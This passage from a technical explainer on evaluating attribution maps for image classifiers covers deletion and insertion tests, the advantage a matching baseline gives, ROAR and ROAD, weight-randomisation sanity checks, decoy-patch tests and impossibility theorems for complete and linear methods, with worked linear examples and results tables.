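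| Method | Magnitude-aligned insertion | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.226 |
| Expected gradients | 0.507 | 0.482 | 0.205 |
| Blur IG | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.128 |
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.261 |
| FRInGe | 0.648 | 0.581 | 0.161 |

FRInGe beat the ten other methods on magnitude-aligned insertion for five of the six networks, but Blur IG was better on ordinary insertion and deletion for all six. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that they tuned their settings for each network on some of the photographs used for scoring, so the scores may be somewhat better than they would be on new photographs.

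The results do not show that Fisher-Rao geometry caused the improvement. Without smoothing, FRInGe did worse than IG on all three measures in the table. It also scored slightly lower on magnitude-aligned insertion than a version that followed the waypoints with the plain gradient, on all six networks. The smoothing terms therefore seem to matter more than the geometry, though the versions had different settings. The comparison also omits IG from Tan's baseline, which would have shown whether a neutral output helps without the special path.

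FRInGe took between 44 seconds and more than 5 minutes per photograph, depending on the network, which was 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps. A simplified version, FRInGe-B, uses only the probability of the explained class and the combined probability of all the others. In a trial with 64 photographs and coarser settings, it took 0.6 seconds, compared with 6.5 for FRInGe and 2.5 for IG, but its attributions missed the correct total by an average of 48%. Its target is also less neutral, because the explained class is meant to fall to 0.001 but a single rival class could hold almost all the remaining probability, which would make the map closer to a contrastive one.

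FRInGe could also be made deliberately contrastive. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest replacing the equal-probability target with one that favours a chosen rival class, or one that divides the probability equally between two classes. They tested only the equal-probability target.

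## Deletion and insertion tests, and why they favour the matching baseline

Martino and Tschiatschek judged FRInGe mainly by insertion and deletion tests, as do many papers that propose a new baseline or path. These tests change the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how the network's score responds, so nobody has to judge the map by eye. But the changed pixels need new values, so whoever runs the test must choose a second reference image, the evaluation baseline. A map usually scores best when this image matches the baseline used to compute the map.

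### How the tests work

A deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the numbers in the image by their attributions, highest first.
2. Replace them in that order with the values at the same positions in the evaluation baseline, and record the network's score along the way.
3. Average the recorded scores.

If C_k is the score after replacing k of the n numbers, the deletion score is

AUDC = (C_0 + C_1 + … + C_n) / (n + 1).

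AUDC is the area under the deletion curve, which plots the network's score against the fraction of the image replaced. For a given evaluation baseline, every map's curve starts at the image's score and ends at the baseline's score. If a map highlights the numbers that the network relies on, the curve should fall early, so a lower AUDC is better.

An insertion test instead starts from the evaluation baseline and restores the highest-ranked numbers first. The score should then rise early, so higher is better.

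Papers differ in details such as whether they track the probability of a class, as Schut and colleagues do, or its logit, so their scores are rarely comparable. A colour photograph has too many numbers to run the network after every replacement, so Schut and colleagues record the score at 200 evenly spaced points. In a trial with 100 photographs, using 1,600 points changed no average by more than 0.0004. They also leave out the few photographs that score no higher than the evaluation baseline, because the curves for those photographs are not expected to fall.

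### Two maps and two replacement colours

The three-pixel model from the discussion of blank baselines, F = −2x_1 + x_2 + x_3, shows how much the evaluation baseline matters. For the image (0, 0.5, 1), IG ranks the pixels 3, 2, 1 from a black baseline and 1, 3, 2 from a white one. The table gives the score after each replacement.

| Replacement | Map | None replaced | One | Two | Three | Deletion score |
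|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black | White baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| White | Black baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| White | White baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

The black-baseline and white-baseline maps each do better when deleted pixels are replaced with their own baseline colour. With white replacements, the top-ranked pixel in the black-baseline map is already white, so deleting it changes nothing. Deleting the second-ranked pixel even raises the score.

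In a linear model, replacing pixel i with x″_i lowers the score by w_i(x_i − x″_i), which is exactly the pixel's IG attribution when x″ is the baseline. An early drop lowers more of the averaged scores than a late one, so the best order puts the largest drops first. IG from the evaluation baseline produces that order, so no other map can score better.

The white-baseline map's poor result with black replacements does not show that the map is wrong, because the map measures each pixel's contribution relative to white and the test measures it relative to black. If the two baselines match, the test can compare methods that share that baseline. It cannot settle which baseline to use, since each replacement value favours the baseline that matches it.

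The example also shows that a deletion test ignores the sign and size of the attributions if the ranking of the pixels stays the same. IG gives the attributions (1, 0, 0.5) from a mid-grey baseline and (2, −0.5, 0) from a white one. The two maps disagree about whether pixel 2 lowers the score or has no effect, but they get the same result in every deletion test because both rank the pixels 1, 3, 2.

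The insertion test also favours the matching baseline here. In a linear model, restoring a set of pixels raises the score by as much as deleting the same set lowers it. A map's insertion and deletion scores therefore add up to the image's score plus the evaluation baseline's score, and this sum is 1.5 in this example. With black replacements, the insertion scores are 1 for the black-baseline map and 0.625 for the white-baseline map, so the black-baseline map again ranks first.

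### An early comparison on photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) reports deletion tests on Inception V4, using 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. One version replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a mean value, and another replaced them with their values in a blurred copy. Baselines of training images and uniform noise, both averaged over many draws, did better than most others in both versions. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the deleted pixels.

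The Distill article pointed out the match and raised the question of whether the uniform baseline would do even better with noise as the replacement, but left that experiment for later. It also warned that the comparison might be unfair, because every map used 500 samples regardless of how many its baseline needed.

Neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a network can still infer much of what a single deleted pixel looked like. Another test therefore replaced a whole box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than a map of random noise. The Distill article suggests this is because most photographs have the object in the middle, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise lies.

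### Five baselines tested against one another

Schut and colleagues tested matching systematically. They used the five baselines from their toucan example both to compute the maps and to replace deleted pixels, which gives 25 combinations. They ran the tests with ResNet50 on the first validation image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows the average deletion scores for IG. Each column is a different test, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

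| IG from | Black deletion | White deletion | Zero deletion | Noise deletion | Blur deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| White | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Zero | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| Noise | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| Blur | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

The matching baseline has the lowest score in four of the five columns, though in the white deletion column it ties with noise. The exception is zero deletion, where IG from noise scores 0.049 and IG from zero scores 0.060. As in the toucan example, "zero" means the average colour of the training images.

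Schut and colleagues drew the noise uniformly over all colours, but do not state whether the map and the test used the same random image. If so, the two baselines were identical; otherwise, they only came from the same distribution. Either way, each IG map used a single noise image, whereas expected gradients averages over many baselines.

The exception cannot occur in a linear model, where the matching baseline always gives the best order. It may occur in other models because IG from zero runs the network only on faded versions of the photograph, while a deletion test scatters replaced values among intact ones. The images between noise and the photograph are also speckled, so they may resemble the test images more closely.

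The results for the method of Schut and colleagues, which moves pixels in blocks, follow the pattern without exception.

| Block method from | Black deletion | White deletion | Zero deletion | Noise deletion | Blur deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 0.183 | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| White | 0.172 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| Zero | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
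| Noise | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Matching matters even more for the block method. With a black baseline, its score rises from 0.011 on black deletion to 0.183 on white deletion, much worse than IG's 0.080 with the same mismatch. The block method beats IG in all five matched pairs but in only 12 of the 20 mismatched ones. A plausible reason is that it runs the network on mixtures of photograph and baseline values, which are very similar to the images in a deletion test with the same baseline.

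The mismatched scores may tell us more about the baselines. Without the matching entry in each column, the IG baselines always rank, from best to worst, as noise, blur, zero, white and black. The block method gives nearly the same order, with black last and white second to last in every column where both are mismatched. This is evidence against the usual black default, and it does not depend on the choice of replacement. However, it comes from a single network, and results vary widely between photographs. On zero deletion, the middle 90% of scores for IG from noise run from 0.001 to 0.212.

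### Comparing methods on one test

Most published comparisons use only one evaluation baseline. Schut and colleagues compared their method with others on a deletion test that sets pixels to zero, and they used a zero baseline for all the path methods below. XRAI, which ranks whole regions, also used IG from zero. Grad-CAM has no baseline, and Schut and colleagues did not apply it to the vision transformer because it requires a different type of network.

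| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block method, 8 blocks | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| XRAI | 0.301 | 0.166 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.520 | 0.124 | – |
| Random ranking | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

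The block method has the lowest score on all three networks. It uses far more computation than plain IG, but that does not fully explain its lead. IG with SmoothGrad averages 25 maps of 256 gradients each, or 6,400 in total, which is not far below the block method's 8,192. On ResNet50, IG with SmoothGrad still scores 0.033, compared with 0.014 for the block method.

On ResNet50, XRAI does no better than a random ranking, although it agreed best with human-marked regions in the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues. The way the test deletes pixels may be part of the reason. A random ranking scatters replaced values over the whole photograph and damages every part of it at once. XRAI removes one connected region at a time, so the rest stays intact for longer. A score close to random therefore does not prove that XRAI's regions are irrelevant to the network.

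Matching may also have affected other comparisons. Tan's deletion test also used the maximum-entropy baseline for its replacements. The blurred replacements in Martino and Tschiatschek's tests suited Blur IG, which beat FRInGe on ordinary insertion and deletion.

### When a new baseline removes a method's lead

Kim and colleagues used ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs to test how much the baseline affects three path methods. Their score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Their zero baseline is a black image, and their mean baseline is a single-colour image made by averaging each colour channel.

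| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubles IG's score and reduces Spectral Integrated Gradients' lead over IG from 0.189 to 0.010. With a mean baseline, Guided IG has the highest score of the three. If a new path is tested only with a black baseline, it could therefore appear to produce an improvement that ordinary IG would get from a different baseline.

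A match between the blurred baseline and the test cannot explain the whole table, because each method does best with a different baseline. Kim and colleagues present the small variation in their method's scores as a sign of robustness. That is useful if the baseline is hard to choose, but the three maps may look different even when their scores are similar.

When Kim and colleagues computed their maps from a logit instead of a probability, the score fell in all nine combinations of data and network, by 0.129 on average. They attribute this to less stable gradients, but probability maps also have an advantage because they explain the same quantity that the test measures, the network's confidence.

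### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a much wider range of replacements. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with 11 evaluation baselines:

- zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the photograph, and the median colour of the dataset
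- uniform and Gaussian noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole photograph or within a small area
- the photograph with its wave strengths or wave positions scrambled, after a Fourier transform has split it into waves.

The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so someone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a replacement that puts it near the top. Insertion gave a more stable ranking on ResNet50, but it was less stable on a vision transformer.

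Picard and colleagues also set out to prove that this instability exists even in linear models. Their first proposition states that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all give the lowest possible score for deletion to zero. Occlusion deletes one pixel at a time and measures the drop in the model's score. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the model's scores for the versions in which a given pixel is visible. If these methods also use zero to represent a missing pixel, all four rank the pixels of a linear model by w_i x_i, which is the best order for this test.

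The second proposition, which adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, wrongly states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by w_i alone, now give the lowest deletion score. They give the highest expected score, because the noise always brightens a pixel, by 0.5 on average, and so raises the score when the pixel's weight is positive. In the three-pixel model, ranking by weight puts pixels 2 and 3 before pixel 1 and gives an average deletion score of 1.875, while the reverse order gives 1.125. The error in the proof is that it places the largest weights first, which maximises the expected sum instead of minimising it.

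In their experiments, Picard and colleagues replace pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them. Replacing pixel i lowers a linear model's score by w_i(x_i − 0.5) on average, so the best order comes from IG with a mid-grey baseline, or from expected gradients with uniform noise. The two propositions were meant to show that the best method depends on the replacement, and the corrected version still supports this. For example, the best order in the three-pixel model is 3, 2, 1 when pixels are set to zero and 1, 3, 2 when they are replaced with noise.

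### Images unlike the training data

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues raised a more general objection to deletion tests. A photograph with thousands of replaced pixels is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. If the score falls, it may be because the test removed important evidence or because the network responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images.

The Distill article treats this objection as serious but points out that it also applies to IG and expected gradients, which run the network on faded or blended images. Anyone who rejects deletion tests for this reason would also need to explain why the gradients on such images can be trusted.

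Picard and colleagues measured how unusual the test images were by comparing each image's features inside the network with those of its nearest neighbour among the training images. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution by this measure. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

The difference makes sense because a good map restores the network's confidence early in an insertion test, while most of the image still consists of replacement values, so those strange images contribute much of the area under the curve. In a deletion test, a good map makes the score drop sharply early on, so most of the area comes from the first few images, which are nearly intact. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the image recognisable to the network. This could also explain why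 insertion rankings are more stable, in which case their stability is not a sign of faithfulness.

Gentler replacements create another problem because they leave more of the original evidence in place. Picard and colleagues measured how much information a replacement removes by how far the network's logits fall, and found that the replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. Some images made entirely of replacement values still received high probabilities for particular classes, so they were not neutral for the network.

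### A replacement fitted to the network

To improve this trade-off, Picard and colleagues generate a replacement image for each network. They start from the average wave strengths r of the images in the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the waves' light and dark bands fall. The aim is to find

φ* = argmin_φ ‖h(image(r, φ))‖²,

where h(image) is the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. If all of these numbers were zero, the logits would depend only on the last layer's constants, whatever the photograph being tested. The average wave strengths are supposed to keep the image reasonably natural. For nine ImageNet networks, the method produced nine very different images.

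By their measures, this replacement removes more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. But the optimisation almost guarantees a good result on both measures. An image with features close to zero has logits close to the constants, and the distance from its features to those of the nearest training image cannot be much larger than the size of that training image's features.

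The guarantee also applies only to the complete replacement image. A deletion test mixes parts of it with parts of a photograph, and the features of that mixture may be far from zero. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best solution. Many different images may also satisfy the same condition, as with Tan's maximum-entropy baseline. If this image were also used as the attribution baseline, the resulting map would again have an advantage because its baseline matches the test's replacement image.

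### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to deal with out-of-distribution images. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, such images are no longer out of distribution for it. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the replaced pixels must have contained information that the remaining pixels lack.

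Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR10, replacing deleted pixels with mean values. After they deleted half of the pixels according to Spectral Integrated Gradients, the retrained network's accuracy was about 30%, lower than for the other methods they tested.

The test takes a lot of compute because it requires training a separate network for each combination of map and fraction of deleted pixels. Ten maps at five fractions would take 50 training runs. The replacement value still matters somewhat, since deleting a pixel that already has that value leaves the image unchanged.

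A deeper problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. The Distill article gives the example of a dataset with two strongly correlated features and a network that uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first feature. But if we delete that feature and retrain, the new network can learn to use the second instead with little change in accuracy, and ROAR would then give the faithful map a poor score.

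The digits with a corner patch pose the same problem, because a network retrained without the patch could learn to read the handwriting instead. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that is hard to replace, which is a property of the data rather than of the original network.

Retraining can also introduce a clue that the original images did not contain. If a map highlights the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

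### Filling in the deleted pixels

Yao Rong and colleagues proposed RemOve And Debias (ROAD) in 2022 to reduce this leak without retraining. ROAD estimates the values of deleted pixels from the pixels that remain, instead of giving them all a fixed value. The deleted region then blends in with its surroundings, so its shape is harder to see.

Kim and colleagues also tested their method with ROAD on ImageNet. Spectral Integrated Gradients had the best combined score on all three networks, and Blur IG was second on each. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ROAD to check whether changes in how a network is trained make its maps less faithful. They computed all their IG maps from a zero baseline, so their results do not show which baseline is best.

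Filling in pixels also has a drawback. Suppose the score is the brightness of pixel 4 in the row of seven pixels from the discussion of blur, so a faithful map ranks that pixel first. If the test replaces it with the average of its two white neighbours, it stays white and the score does not change. The score can fall only after the test also deletes some of the neighbours.

This replacement is also similar to a blurred baseline. In a linear model, the best pixel to delete first is the one with the largest product of w_i and the difference between the pixel and its estimate. Filling in pixels from their neighbours may therefore favour maps that emphasise edges, including those made with a narrow blur. Blur IG's good results with ROAD are consistent with this, though they do not prove it.

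More powerful image generators can make the problem worse. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but the generator replaces the deleted snow with more snow, so the network's score barely changes. In another of their examples, one method deleted scattered pixels and another deleted a more structured pattern, but both received the same deletion score because the generator reconstructed the same content. A map's low score may then reflect the generator's quality rather than which pixels the network uses.

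### Combining deletion and insertion

Another proposal keeps the simple replacements but combines the two tests. Stefan Blücher, Johanna Vielhaben and Nils Strodthoff found in 2024 that the ranking of six attribution methods depended on the replacement. They introduced the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and obtained more consistent rankings. Kim and colleagues use the same subtraction for their main score and argue that it cancels some of the distortion caused by altered images.

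When Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, the rankings still changed. They think Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings because their replacements removed relatively little information.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cannot remove the effect of matching, as a linear model shows. In that model, the insertion score equals a constant minus the deletion score, so the combined score is the constant minus twice the deletion score and ranks the maps exactly as the deletion test does. In the three-pixel model, the combined score with black replacements is 0.5 for the black-baseline map and −0.25 for the white-baseline map. With white replacements, it is −1 for the black-baseline map and 1.25 for the white-baseline map.

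## Tests with scrambled weights and known answers

Randomisation tests keep the image the same and replace the network's weights with random numbers to see whether the saliency map changes. Researchers also train networks on images where they know in advance which pixels carry the evidence. Unlike deletion and insertion tests, which alter the image and leave the network unchanged, neither approach needs replacement pixels, but the attribution baseline can still affect the result.

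### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned in training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that if a map stays the same when those weights become random, it cannot help anyone find out what the network has learned. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
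3. Scramble the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They ran the test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They measured the similarity between maps partly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it for both the signed attributions and their absolute values.

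The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

IG gave a mixed result. Its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. By that measure, IG on Inception v3 did as well as the plain gradient.

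In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each image. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Many values in the IG maps changed sign, but the shape of the digit or garment was still clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

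### Why the bird stays visible

IG multiplies each average slope by x_i − x′_i, which does not depend on the weights. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of five pixels and the baseline is black, each attribution is the pixel's value times its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trained weights | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
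| Random weights | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| IG, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| IG, random | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 |

If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 and IG seems to fail the test. If we keep the signs, the correlation is −0.05 and IG passes. Switching to a mid-grey baseline, with the same image and weights, lowers the rank correlation of the absolute values from 1 to 0.21.

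Sundararajan and Taly made this argument in their reply to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they get zero attribution from any network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly set the same half of the positions to zero in two unrelated lists of positive numbers, the correlation rose above 0.8.

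They then repeated the test on 50 MNIST images, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation of absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the image by two unrelated random vectors gives two maps with an average correlation of 0.424, so multiplying by brightness accounts for almost all of the remaining similarity. With signed attributions, the correlation fell to 0.

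Shared zeros cannot explain the junco result, because most photographs contain few pure black pixels. The other two causes, multiplication by brightness and the loss of signs, do apply to photographs. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product.

The two groups therefore largely agree about the numbers. Sundararajan and Taly blame the display and recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately. In their own signed maps of an 8, parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative as the weights became random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at the maps is not enough to tell a trained network from a random one. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that careful display needs more work. They also say they have not shown IG to be trustworthy,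 only that this test did not show it to be untrustworthy.

A random network can also respond to edges itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs. The slope at a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLUs that take input from that pixel are on. In an area of uniform colour, the same ReLUs are on everywhere, so the slopes are equal. At an edge the pattern changes, and so can the slope. A map that shows edges may therefore accurately describe a random network.

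### Noisy maps do well, and some maps should not change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but argue that the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. Their first objection concerns noise. The structural similarity index (SSIM), another common way to compare maps, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

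(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have an average covariance of 0, so this factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise for every map would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, which makes IG maps somewhat noisy too. Binder and colleagues suggest that these fluctuations are partly why gradient-based methods do so well in the test.

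Their second objection is that scrambling weights may leave much of the network's behaviour intact. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. Suppose the score is 3x_1 + w·x_2, where x_1 takes the skip connection and w is a weight in the scrambled layer. If w changes from 0.5 to −0.2, the IG attributions for the image (1, 1) with a black baseline change from 3 and 0.5 to 3 and −0.2. The map barely changes because most of the score still comes from x_1. Binder and colleagues found a similar effect in ResNet-34, where the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after one layer near the top was scrambled.

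Even without skip connections, the lower layers work normally when only the upper ones are random. If a lower layer responds ten times as strongly to a face as to the grass around it, random weights above it are unlikely to reverse that difference. When equal numbers of strong and weak values enter one neuron, the chance that the weak ones contribute more is at most about 3%, according to a formula by Binder and colleagues. A faithful map should therefore still highlight the face.

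Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a deletion test. They blurred up to 30 of the highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat the gradient and IG on the deletion test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a score among the neurons one layer at a time.

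This contradiction does not show which test is wrong. Blurring a patch changes it most where it has sharp edges, and Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, so using blurred patches as replacements may have favoured that method. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different replacements give different results. They advise using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to choose between methods that pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, similarly calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

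### Repairing the test

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which they took up again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures altogether. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to satellite and aerial images, gives the formula as

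(complexity of the random network's map − complexity of the original map) / complexity of the original map.

Entropy is one way to measure complexity. If we divide the absolute attributions in the five-pixel example by their sum, the trained network's map has an entropy of 0.79 and the random network's has 0.92, an increase of 17%. Both maps still rank the pixels in the same order.

This fix can also fail, since two very different maps can be equally complex. If scrambling the weights had turned (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), the map would highlight the opposite end of the image, but the rise in complexity would be 0. The measure relies on random networks usually spreading their attributions more evenly than trained ones.

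### When the right map looks random

Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. Most photographs in ImageNet show one main object, so a trained network and a random one can both produce maps that outline it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore combined several objects in each image and let only one of them determine the label. In one example, they trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same images. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network, and even Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

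A faithful map can also fail the test. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version of MNIST with specks of noise scattered over every image, whose brightness encodes the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, but its expected gradients map, with training images as baselines, looked just like the map of a random network that could only guess. The evidence was scattered over the image, so a faithful map had to look like noise. This example is artificial, and the article notes that people normally run the test on unmodified images. But even for ordinary photographs, nobody knows what the map of an accurate network should look like.

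### The patch in the corner

Tests with planted evidence avoid this problem because they provide an answer to compare the map with. In a simple case, the Distill article's decoy MNIST, the digits have a corner patch that encodes the label. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the patch, although an edge detector gave a more convincing picture. The article did not report this test for IG from a single baseline, but a small model shows how it could fail.

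On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the patch for digit y has a brightness of y/9. Let p be the brightness of the patch in a given image, and suppose the network's score for digit y is

F_y = max(0, 1 − |9p − y|).

This score is 1 if the patch has the right brightness for y and 0 if it has the brightness for any other digit. The pen strokes have no effect on it, so they always get zero attribution, and by completeness the patch gets the image's score minus the baseline's score.

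| Baseline | Patch of a 0 | Patch of a 4 | Patch of a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training images, maps averaged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each blank baseline hides or weakens the evidence for some digit. With a black baseline, the map of a 0 is blank, even though the network relies on the patch as much for a 0 as for any other digit. Checking the baseline's score would reveal the problem, since a black image scores 1 for the digit 0. Using training images as baselines and averaging the resulting maps gives the patch the same attribution for every digit, if all ten digits are equally common.

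Shih and colleagues tested GANMEX on images of objects pasted onto scenes, where the right answer is also partly known. On these images, IG came closer to the right answer with a GANMEX baseline than with a zero baseline.

A network may not use a planted clue. A network trained on decoy MNIST could ignore the patch and classify the digit by its shape, and then a map that highlighted the patch would be wrong. The Distill article ruled this out by testing the network without the patch. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends checks of this kind and describes a stricter alternative, which is to use a model simple enough for people to read its reasoning directly. The linear models in the earlier examples are this simple, but a method that gives correct maps for them may still give wrong ones for a deep network.

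A planted clue is also usually easier to find than the cues in real images. A bright patch in a fixed position is much simpler than the many overlapping cues that distinguish two breeds of dog, so success on decoy MNIST is weak evidence that a method will succeed on ImageNet.

### What a complete and linear map cannot tell

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested attributions against questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would make the model more likely to approve a loan, or whether an X-ray model responds to small changes in a watermark. They proved that for some questions like these, IG and other complete and linear methods may be no better than guessing.

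An example with one pixel shows why. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and we want to know whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score. The table compares four possible networks.

| Network | Score at pixel value x | IG attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2x | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 3x up to 0.4, then 2 − 2x | 1 | Score falls |
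| C | 4x up to 0.25, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| D | 1 − 2x up to 0.25, then 2x | 0 | Score rises |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Networks A, B and C all get an attribution of 1, although brightening the pixel has a different effect in each. Network D gets an attribution of 0, although it behaves exactly like A near 0.5. So increasing an input with a positive attribution may not raise the score, and small changes to an input with an attribution of zero may still affect the score.

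Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the network is A or B. Both networks have an attribution of 1, so the person answers "A" with the same probability q for either one. The answer is right with probability q for network A and 1 − q for network B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs, under two conditions:

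- The baseline must lie outside the range of values that the question is about. If the baseline is a distribution, some of it must lie outside.
- The set of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

For any complete and linear method and any rule for deciding between two given behaviours from an attribution, the theorem then states that

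specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all networks with one behaviour, and specificity is its lowest probability of being right over all networks with the other. Guessing makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so no rule can do better than guessing in the worst case.

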